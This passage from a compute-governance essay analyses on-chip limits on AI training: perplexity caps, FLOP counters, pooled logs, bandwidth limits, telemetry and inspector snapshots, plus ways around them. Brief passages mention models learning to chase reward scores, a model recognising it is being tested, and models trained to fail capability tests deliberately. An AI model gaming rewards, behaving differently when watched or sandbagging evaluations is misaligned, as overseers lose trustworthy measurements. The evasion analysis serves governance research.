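That is close to the log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 at which Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities", in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

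The first limit might be close. OpenAI measures its models' loss on unpublished text from its own code. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month, and 0.732 for an unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had been falling by 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast as before. If that continued, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the unreleased model.

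Perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP. When a better algorithm or cleaner data improves a model's predictions, the loss falls even if the computing power stays the same, so these improvements would not make a limit on loss outdated.

It would still become outdated for another reason. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. The effect is obvious in OpenAI's models. The table shows their loss beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built with the method of Ho and colleagues.

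| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is considerably more capable. Kaplan argues that a low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but that a high loss doesn't show that it is weak.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated from 19 reasoning models with public weights that capability rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

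Kaplan also objects that customers don't pay for low perplexity, so a developer under a cap could let it get worse and lose almost nothing, whereas a worse capability score usually means a worse product. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ways of raising perplexity without reducing capability.

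A cap might also push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because flaws in the reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, according to 机器之心, the misbehaviour score was 3.19 for the smallest of four recent models and 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and caution is warranted because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

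Larsen and colleagues would nevertheless welcome a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of rules. They worry most that companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them, so anyone who broke the limit or stole the algorithms could catch up very quickly. They worry less about the difficulty of comparing perplexity across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the perplexity per token, but it is possible to correct for this, as Ivanov did.

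### Could a chip calculate perplexity?

Pachocki's plan relies on promises by developers and doesn't involve the hardware. The chips in a training run already calculate a loss for every batch, because the backward pass starts from it. This loss would be of limited help, since it is calculated on whatever text the developer supplies, and in the chip's memory it is one unlabelled number among billions.

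To produce a meaningful figure, the device would need an agreed text that was not in the training data, the rules for dividing that text into tokens, and the probability the model gave to each token. The calculation would take little computation. Running a million tokens through a model with 100 billion weights takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or three and a half minutes on one H100 at full speed.

The main difficulty is ensuring that the result belongs to the right model. The device would have to verify that the weights it was testing were the ones in training, although each chip in a large run holds only a part of them, and that the probabilities were the model's genuine output. The guarantee processor proposed by Petrie and colleagues, which sits between the chip and the outside world, could perhaps do this with the developer's cooperation. Under a cap, however, the developer would want the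 model to predict badly, and could train it to do so on anything that resembled the test. The capability tests that Petrie and colleagues imagine have the same weakness, and although a perplexity test takes less computation, it is no harder to fail on purpose.

### Computing power that the final run leaves out

The FLOP of a training run can also understate what went into the model. The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on text written by a stronger one, the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion weights, which itself took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, writes 2 trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion weights. Using the rules of thumb for training and inference:

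- The student's training takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- The teacher's writing takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ FLOP, all of it inference.

The student may not match the teacher, but it benefits from a training run about eighty times the size of its own. A counter on the student's chips would record only the student's 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Ansari lists distillation as one way around a compute threshold. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of efficiency gains because the extra computing power might have distorted the result.

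Further training of a finished model causes a similar difficulty. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were public. Nobody can withdraw the published weights, so the MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on training such models further. To enforce that limit, a chip would have to detect whether a run started from random weights or a finished model, but a counter starts at zero in both cases.

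Finally, a model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and more computation at this stage often improves the answer. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmark scores can depend heavily on it. Their list gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, and the same weights would score differently with fewer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that experts disagree about whether a threshold should include computing power used after pretraining or while the model is in use. Including inference would also count ordinary chatbot use, but excluding it would miss much of the computing power used in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a task by ordinary inference and then learns from the ones that score well.

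### Changing the number later

Anyone who sets a FLOP threshold has to expect to change it. *Taking control* (2023), an early proposal for a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, said that the international authority would need to update its thresholds as algorithms improved. The EU's AI Act allows updates but has no automatic formula for them. The MIRI draft treaty allows the quickest changes, since the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

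A threshold wired permanently into a chip could not change with any of these decisions. Petrie's licence calculation assumes that a chip works for five years. With a sixfold efficiency gain each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when the chip left the factory would need 10²⁶ ÷ 6⁵, or about 1.3 × 10²², five years later, but the chip's threshold would still be 10²⁶.

The manufacturer could instead keep the threshold in firmware and let the authority replace it with a signed update. An owner who wanted to train a forbidden model would not install the update unless the chip stopped working without it, as with the guarantee processor. That requirement would again make every chip depend on regular contact with an authority, and whoever controlled the signing key could lower the limit to almost nothing or raise it for favored owners.

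A chip without outside contact could lower its limit every month on a preset schedule. It would need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back, and somebody would have to choose the rate of decline before the chip left the factory. With yearly efficiency gains anywhere between one- and fiftyfold, the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP two years later could be anywhere from 4 × 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

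## Why one chip sees too little of a training run

A compute threshold applies to a whole training run, but a counter on a chip records only that chip's own operations. At full speed, a data-centre accelerator performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In a large run it manages perhaps 40% of that, because it often has to wait for data. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

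A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 29,000 chips, each doing about 0.0035% of the work. A chip processing customers' prompts at the same rate would perform just as many operations.

A real run gives almost the same figure per chip. In August 2026 the open research project Marin began training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), 23 billion of the model's 535 billion weights are active at a time. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the planned total as 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over about three months, on 11 Nvidia systems of 72 GPUs each. That comes to 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per GPU.

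Suppose a regulator nevertheless tried to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP by capping each chip. If the world had a million chips and someone could use them all, the cap would have to be

10²⁶ ÷ 10⁶ = 10²⁰ FLOP per chip

A chip running at 40% of full speed would reach the cap in 250,000 seconds, a little under three days, and would then have to stop for good, whatever it had been doing. The actual stock of chips is much larger. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates it at the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, which would lower the cap to 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A chip running at the same speed would reach that in less than four and a half hours.

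Nobody controls all the world's chips, so the regulator could set the cap with a smaller evader in mind. But even for an evader with 100,000 chips, the cap would have to be as low as 10²¹ FLOP per chip. A chip would reach that after 29 days of work, and owners expect to use their chips for years. Resetting the counters every month wouldn't help, because the run could continue after each reset. Limiting a run requires either combining the counts across chips or preventing the chips from working together.

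### What passes between the chips

Developers divide a run among chips in several ways, often at once. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes the main ones. In data parallelism, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different text. After every batch, the groups combine their adjustments to the weights so that the copies stay identical. Developers also have to split a model that is too large for one chip, so that different chips hold different layers, parts of the same layer or different experts.

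A chip does much the same arithmetic whether it works with ten other chips or thirty thousand. Chips form a single training run by exchanging data, so a device that has to recognise a large run needs to monitor or control those exchanges.

### A count that travels with the data

The guarantee processor, which sits between a chip and the outside world, is well placed to track the total computation in a training run. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed that it attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result it sends to another chip, showing how much computation went into that result. Adding up the receipts, back to the random weights at the start, would give the total for the run. If combining two results would take the total over the limit, the processor would block the operation. Trusted developers could have licences for a higher limit.

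The addition is hard because chips in a training run keep sending results back and forth. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the three-part report by Petrie and colleagues, gives an example. One chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and returns the result with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds this total to its own 2,000, it counts its first 2,000 operations twice and gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000.

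The error grows quickly with the number of exchanges, and a large run has hundreds of thousands. If two chips each performed one operation before every exchange and then added their totals together, both would record 2,046 operations after ten exchanges, when the two chips had performed only 20 in total.

In 2024 Petrie and colleagues listed double counting as an open question. The 2025 design solves it by keeping a separate count for every chip:

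1. Before a job, the owner turns each chip off and on again, which clears its memory. Its guarantee processor starts a new session with a count of zero.
2. The processor keeps a log with one entry for each chip whose work could have influenced the data it now holds.
3. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it sends the whole log first.
4. The receiving processor adds any chips that are missing from its own log. For a chip that both logs contain, it keeps the higher count.

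In the example, the first chip ends up with entries of 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for its partner, a total of 3,000.

The log is small because each entry takes only 28 bytes. A run on 29,000 chips would need about 0.8 megabytes, and a run on a million would need about 30 megabytes. Few other facts about a run are as easy to pool. If each of a million chips also sent a compact description of its calculations, the record would grow by 10 gigabytes a second, which is too fast for a solid-state drive. A group of chips could therefore fairly easily keep a shared record of how much it had computed, but not of which calculations it had run.

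This becomes a problem once the model is in use. The finished weights carry the log of their training, and everything the model writes has a slightly higher total than the weights do. A model trained to the limit could not answer any questions unless the device detected inference and exempted it.

### Results disguised as data

The larger weakness is that every training run needs data from outside the group, and the results of an earlier or parallel run could enter with that data, without their log. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this FLOP "laundering" and proposes two remedies, both based on a hash, a short digital fingerprint that identifies a file.

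Under one scheme, an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling it, and vouches for its hash. Under the other, a chip accepts data only if its hash has been on record for some time, for instance on a public blockchain. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month wait, a run ten times as large would take at least 30 months by the report's estimate. The processor could accept small amounts of unexplained data without these checks, but it would log them so that they couldn't add up unnoticed.

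The same rules would apply to honest developers. A company that wanted to train on last month's news or its customers' latest conversations would have to wait three months or show the data to an auditor. Someone would also have to employ enough auditors to examine trillions of tokens, some of them written by other AI models.

Petrie and colleagues also acknowledged in 2024 that mixture-of-experts models could partly escape the count, because a chip training one expert might not detect the others. That would apply to experts trained separately, but in models like Marin's the experts train together. According to Huxiu, traffic between them was such a bottleneck that Marin's team wrote its own software to handle it.

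### Limiting the connections

Slow connections could keep chips from combining. Ansari describes a proposal to limit communication to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group, or pod, of chips. Within a pod, H100s exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second. The proposal goes back to a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

The cluster limit that Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024 works similarly. The chips would confirm with one another which of them belonged to the cluster and check that its combined speed was below a maximum. They could communicate only very slowly with anything outside the cluster, though this limit might be averaged over several days so that users could load data quickly at the start of a job. The main advantage of this rule is that the device wouldn't need any information about the work the chips were doing.

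A limit on communication speed would be very effective against conventional training. Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, if copies of the model had to combine their adjustments over a home internet connection. At 60 megabits per second, each of the 235,000 exchanges would take eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years. Over a single link of 1 gigabyte per second, each exchange would take an hour and a half, and the run would take 40 years.

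### Training over slow connections

Researchers have since found ways to train with far fewer exchanges. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. In tests, the groups trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. Other methods shrink each exchange by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest ones.

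*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that combined these ideas and reports that it was the largest of its kind up to March 2026. The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links. About 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, and anyone could join. The groups trained for 20 minutes, spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, and began again, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

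The model performed about as well as older models of its size trained in conventional data centres. It scored 67.1% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 70B on several other tests.

The proposed limit of 1 gigabyte per second would not have hindered this run. Each group sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, at 14 bits per change, or about 2 gigabytes per exchange. With 20 groups, each had to receive about 40 gigabytes. Even if all of it arrived during the 70-second pause, eight chips together would have received only about 0.6 gigabytes per second.

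A much lower limit, such as 1 megabyte per second, would have turned the 70 seconds into 11 hours. That would be more than enough for a text chatbot, since a token takes up only a few bytes, but loading a 500-gigabyte model would take almost six days. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training but permit legitimate large computations. He rates bandwidth limits on the chip "speculative", the lowest feasibility rating.

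Covenant-72B still used about 200 times less compute than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI considers training over the internet feasible at frontier scale but doubts that its supporters will gather enough chips this decade. In December 2025, the largest runs over the internet were about a thousand times smaller than the largest conventional ones. They had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, they would catch up in five and a half years.

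This is more reassuring about volunteers than about an evader who already has the chips. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish decentralised training, which depends on contributions from a community, from distributed training, which uses several clusters and needs no volunteers. Under a strict cluster limit, the owner of 29,000 chips might have to divide them into about 400 pods of 72.

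The method becomes less efficient as the number of groups increases. Going from one group to eight wastes about a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing power as a conventional run. On the same curve, 400 pods would need about three times as much, so a limit on cluster size might triple the cost of a forbidden run. That could deter a company but probably not a determined state.

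Large companies also have an innocent reason to improve these methods, because one site may not have enough electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

The travelling log would handle low-communication training better than a speed limit would. A guarantee processor would treat updates that arrive over the internet without a log as outside data. In a run like Covenant-72B, each group would receive about 2.7 terabytes of them a day, far too much to qualify as a small exception. But the delay rule would have to impose a delay longer than a few seconds. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a few seconds might be enough to hamper parallel runs, but that would hardly affect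 groups that exchange results every 20 minutes.

### Looking for split runs from outside

Cloud companies might detect split runs without any new hardware. Seferis and Fist call the splitting "compute structuring", after dividing a bank transaction into sums too small to report. A developer might train in stages, using a different account for each, or run many parts at once with different providers. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that BLOOM's training could have been hidden as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. BLOOM is an open language model.

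Seferis and Fist's method has two steps. First, each provider checks whether a job exceeds any of three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. The provider classes a job that exceeds all three as training, and a job that exceeds one or two as potentially training. The second step adds up all of a customer's suspicious jobs that follow one another, or that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the sum is too large or grows too quickly, an inspector takes a closer look.

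For this to work, Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- The providers can record the necessary measurements without violating their customers' privacy.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share reports on large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- Developers want to finish within about 18 months, so forcing a run to take three years or more is as good as preventing it.

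Report sharing is only partly in place so far. Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the EU and China would all have to cooperate.

The first step's classification is deliberately crude and detects large jobs more than it detects training. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to take at least three years without crossing the speed threshold, the threshold would have to be about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which 2,600 chips reach at 40% of full speed. This threshold would flag any customer with more chips than that, including one running a popular chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because few companies are large enough to cause them and an unnecessary inspection is better than a missed run. Accepting them is reasonable when an alarm leads to a phone call or a visit, but not when it automatically stops the chips.

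The crudeness has an advantage, since an evader can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations it needs. Seferis and Fist make the same argument about bandwidth, where it is weaker. They considered methods that cut communication by a factor of 500 and argued that even a factor of 1,000 would leave enough traffic to detect. The Covenant-72B training run cut it by a factor of about 4,400 by exchanging results once every 30 steps and compressing them 146-fold. Each group sent 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes, which is still measurable but not unusual for a cloud customer.

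They also doubted that results from four servers and models of up to a billion weights would hold for larger runs. Covenant-72B has weakened that argument too. They concede that their method would fail if the parts of a run could train while exchanging almost no data, and that the evidence would then have to come from the chips.

Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because much of the computation can be inference. In INTELLECT-2, a run that Epoch AI describes, more than 800 machines across the internet generated attempts at solving problems, and a smaller central group trained on the best of them. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing power as the training. A provider that hosted only some of the generating machines would have seen only inference, because that was all those machines were doing.

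Finally, the calculation is done separately for each customer, so it depends on providers detecting false names and front companies. It also covers only rented chips, not those in an owner's private data centre.

### What a pooled trigger depends on

A guarantee processor that relies on logs from other chips must verify that the logs are genuine, so each chip needs an identity and a secret key. In the design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the owner first declares which chips will exchange data. Each processor then gets its partners' public keys, either from an authority, which can approve or refuse the cluster, or from a table stored on the device. After that, it encrypts everything it sends. Encrypting the fast links between H100s would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

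With this arrangement, tampering with one chip can affect others. To save effort, each chip encrypts its messages to all recipients with the same key, so an attacker who broke into one recipient could send false messages in the sender's name. As a proposed countermeasure, the sender would periodically sign a summary of its past messages with a key that only it has.

Chips without the device are a more basic problem, because they keep no logs and their results can enter the pool only as outside data. Petrie and colleagues noted in 2024 that restricting new chips to small clusters achieves little if people can build larger ones from unrestricted chips. The millions of accelerators already in use would first have to wear out or come under some other kind of control.

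Stolen and hidden chips were the main reason for putting the trigger on the chip. Such chips could still pool their counts offline using a stored table of keys, but they could not get an auditor's approval for new data or check a public record. Accepting unexplained data would let a forbidden run pass through them in pieces. If they refused it, they would also refuse the measurements for a weather forecast, and the owner would again depend on an outside authority for ordinary work.

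## What a chip could read without exposing the model

An accelerator has to work with everything its user wants to keep secret. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic points out that the arithmetic needs the actual weights and inputs and produces the actual outputs. During training, the chip also handles the training data, and the program it runs contains the developer's methods.

The weights are usually the most valuable part. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, and anyone who copies the file gets the result of the whole training run. The data and code would help a competitor repeat the run. Customers' queries may contain medical records or business plans, so a company that let a regulator's device read them might break privacy law or its own contracts.

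Some customers don't even trust the company that runs the chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that an ordinary server keeps prompts, answers and weights unencrypted in the host computer's memory, where the operator or an intruder with enough access can read them. Nvidia and Intel sell a protected mode that encrypts this data, and the paper shows how to remove most of the slowdown it causes. A customer who uses this mode to shut out the cloud company is unlikely to welcome a government monitor.

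Governments also have secrets to protect. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered only methods that might work between states while protecting models, data and code from theft. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance.

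A device that reads less is easier to accept but provides less information. A training kill switch might need to determine whether a chip is busy, whether it is training a model, how large the run is, or how capable the model is. The table lists the possible readings from least to most revealing.

| Reading | What it could expose | Cost | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and memory probes | Almost nothing about the content | Some speed, or much of the memory | Whether the chip is busy |
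| Physical telemetry | Possibly the model's design | Almost none | Whether the chip is training |
| Performance counters | The model's dimensions | From slight to a fiftyfold slowdown | How much this chip has computed |
| Weight snapshots with training records | Weights, data and methods, during an inspection | Storage and partial retraining | The run's size and the model's test scores |
| Full view of instructions and memory | Everything | Unknown | All of these, in principle |

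### Probes for chips whose reports nobody trusts

The owner of a GPU can reset, forge or suppress the readings it reports. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to infer what a GPU was doing without relying on its reports. An outside challenger sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If another program is using the same circuits, the answer takes longer.

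They built four probes, each of which puts a load on a different part of the chip:

- **Hashing.** The GPU tries inputs until the hash of one falls below a target. This occupies the ordinary cores and the memory.
- **Repeated squaring.** Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra cores can't speed up the chain.
- **Matrix multiplication.** This occupies the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI.
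- **Memory test.** The challenger fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and later requests a hash that depends on it. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer comes late.

The challenger must be able to check the answers with little computation. To check that A × B = C, it can pick a random column x of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × x) with C × x. With tables of 32,768 rows and columns, the GPU's multiplication takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, while five such checks take about 3 × 10¹⁰. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

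On an H100, the memory test used 60 gigabytes of random data. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the host computer's memory. A language model with 72 billion weights caused a visible delay because it didn't fit in the GPU's memory alongside the data. Larger models also slowed the computing puzzles more than smaller ones did.

All these models were running inference, however. A late answer shows that something else is using the chip, but a weather simulation might delay the answer as much as training would. Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for a suspicious delay and report no false alarm rates.

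The computing puzzles run continuously, which uses extra power and slows legitimate work. The memory test uses little power because it runs only at random, about once a minute on average, but it takes up three quarters of an 80-gigabyte H100's memory all the time. Both need a challenger connected to the chip, so neither would work on a stolen chip in a warehouse. Monfared and colleagues also accept that another GPU of the same model could answer in the chip's place.

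### Power and other physical readings

Physical telemetry can distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari use nine readings that a GPU can report every second without slowing down, including power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data traffic. None of these readings contains model weights or text.

Training can be recognised partly by the weight update after each batch, which inference lacks. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* explains that memory speed limits this step, so the chip's power draw drops briefly. The paper reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training, inference and other work using only the current in the power cable, across 17 language models and 25 other programs.

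Physical readings carry some privacy risk. The same paper cites attacks that recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks from signals such as magnetic fields. But Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, concludes that no existing attack of this kind can reliably recover the weights of a model with billions of them, although they can reveal its architecture.

The risk presumably depends on how finely the device measures. The workload paper sampled the current ten million times a second, but accuracy hardly fell at about 39,000 samples a second, a rate 256 times lower. A monitor could therefore discard most of the detail. The paper didn't test how much of the model's design this would hide.

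A monitor can also work without any examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a GPU's supply current while it was idle or doing inference, then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

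These results come from one GPU and a small model, and they depend heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm during 99.97% of idle time, which is an obvious failure. Including training in the recordings is more dangerous because the monitor can then miss hidden training without any visible sign of failure. In one case, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold hid a run completely. An automatic trigger based on this method would also need a clean recording of every new kind of permitted work, or it would stop the chip when that work ran.

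### Why power doesn't give the size of a run

It might seem easy to get from the power draw to the amount of computation, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe the relationship as

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy per operation varies with the voltage, the precision of the numbers, their values and where in memory they are. The owner controls all of these, and a power meter shows none of them. A small number of energy-intensive operations can therefore draw as much power as a large number of operations that each use less energy.

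Kimpson and colleagues asked how much hidden work could be consistent with a chip's power record. Suppose an owner declares 16-bit work that keeps an A100 busy half the time. The chip runs simpler 8-bit operations twice as fast, so in the remaining half it could perform as many of them as it could 16-bit operations in the whole period. The total energy use must also be plausible for the declared work, but the owner can do that work with less energy than the verifier has to allow for and use the difference for hidden work.

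In calculations based on A100 measurements, hidden work could reach 1.16 times the chip's full declared capacity in the worst case. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Under the most favourable extra conditions, such as letting the verifier rerun the declared work at the clock speed and voltage it had observed, the limit fell to 0.059 times declared capacity.

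Even 0.059 is a lot in a large data centre. At full speed, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could perform 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If the same fraction applied to them, the power record would leave room for

0.059 × 8.6 × 10²⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is five times the EU's threshold. The meter in this calculation is perfect, so a more accurate one wouldn't help.

### Counting the operations themselves

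Performance counters avoid much of this ambiguity because they count events inside the chip, such as arithmetic operations and bytes loaded from memory. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check the size of a model during inference. It reads the counters for each kernel, a small program that performs one step of the work, such as a multiplication. The counts depend on the dimensions of the tables being multiplied, so they reveal roughly how large the model is.

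The check looks for violations of a company's claim about its model's size. If the company claims a minimum size, the software searches for a smaller model that would produce the same counts. The code in sept-usc's *Wave* repository tests this with claims 25% below and 25% above the true size. It also tests claims about a maximum size, including cases where someone has split the model's large multiplications into smaller ones to make the model look smaller.

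According to Rahman and Tajdari, reading *Wave*'s 24 counters for each kernel adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. They attribute the slowdown to the software that reads the counters, Nvidia's Nsight Compute, which is meant for debugging rather than constant monitoring. Such tools often have to repeat the same work because they can't collect every count at once. *Omniwise* (2025) reports that collecting a complete set on AMD's chips takes about 14 repetitions.

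Coarser counters add much less overhead. The profiler in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) adds little while measuring the use of tensor cores, other processing units and memory bandwidth every 20 milliseconds. Dedicated circuits could also read detailed counters without interrupting the computation. In *ShadowScope* (2025), a small validator on a simulated GPU compares the counts with a stored model of how a program should behave. It hardly slows the GPU because it runs alongside the computation. However, it checks for departures from a known program, which is easier than recognising training in a program nobody has recorded.

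Engineers may therefore be able to solve the slowdown. The loss of privacy is harder to avoid, since *Wave* depends on the counts revealing something about the model. Chip designers face the same difficulty when they want counter data from customers' GPUs to improve their products. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025) names privacy as one of the main obstacles and criticises existing methods for not protecting it.

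Like any count on a single chip, these figures can't give the size of a training run, and they don't show what the model has learned.

### Snapshots for inspectors

Shavit's 2023 proposal offers a way to answer the questions about size and capability, but it requires inspectors. The firmware would occasionally record a hash of the weights held in the chip's memory. The owner would keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would later take a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to match each recorded hash with a transcript. The inspectors and the owner would then check the transcript by repeating parts of the training to see whether this produced the recorded weights.

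With a verified transcript, inspectors could determine how much computing power the run used, whether the data contained particular material, and how much of the training was reinforcement learning. They could also run the finished model on benchmarks.

The snapshots have an advantage over counters because a snapshot from one chip leads to the record of the whole run. If 29,000 of a million chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 102 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

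The hashes reveal almost nothing about the weights. But the checks need the real weights and data, so they have to run somewhere neither side can steal them. Shavit considered purely cryptographic methods too inefficient for the largest runs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a separate facility instead. Devices on a data centre's cables would record hashes of everything that entered or left, and an auditor could later require the owner to send the matching data to the facility for checking. This design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

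Both proposals find violations after they happen. An automatic trigger can't wait for an inspection, and a single chip can hardly repeat parts of a training run that used 29,000 chips.

### A processor that can read everything

The remaining option is to give a trusted processor, such as the guarantee processor described earlier, access to the chip's instructions and memory. It could read the training program, track the weights and perhaps run capability tests, although a developer could still train the model to fail them.

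Baker and colleagues expect security features on the chip to offer the clearest view of how it is used. But they list as unsolved the basic problem of how even trusted system software could identify the code, model and data in use when the owner might have deliberately obscured them.

### If only the verdict leaves the chip

The privacy objections have a good answer, because owners mainly have to fear their secrets leaving the chip. The chip has to handle those secrets anyway, so a circuit beside it could read everything, send nothing out, and only decide whether the work may continue.

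A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a device that sent one answer per second would need about 50,000 years to transmit 200 gigabytes of weights. But the same device could transmit a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes, and anyone who had already copied the encrypted weights could then use the key to read them.

A trigger that can only halt the chip sends far fewer signals, but their timing also carries information. It could transmit about 16 bits by choosing which second of the day to halt the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* treats similar leaks as a serious problem at data-centre scale. It proposes a gateway to remove messages hidden in packet headers and traffic timing, because hashes cannot prevent them.

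The owner therefore has to trust that the trigger contains no such channel. Publishing the design would help, but the owner would also need to know that the factory had followed it. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as a problem for further research. A government would find it especially hard to trust a chip from a rival's factory.

An authority that can update an outdated threshold may also be able to change what the trigger looks for. A rule that stopped the chip whenever a customer's query contained a certain name would make the switch a censorship tool, and if the rule were secret, the customer would see only a failed job. Owners could insist that every rule be published and signed by several parties.

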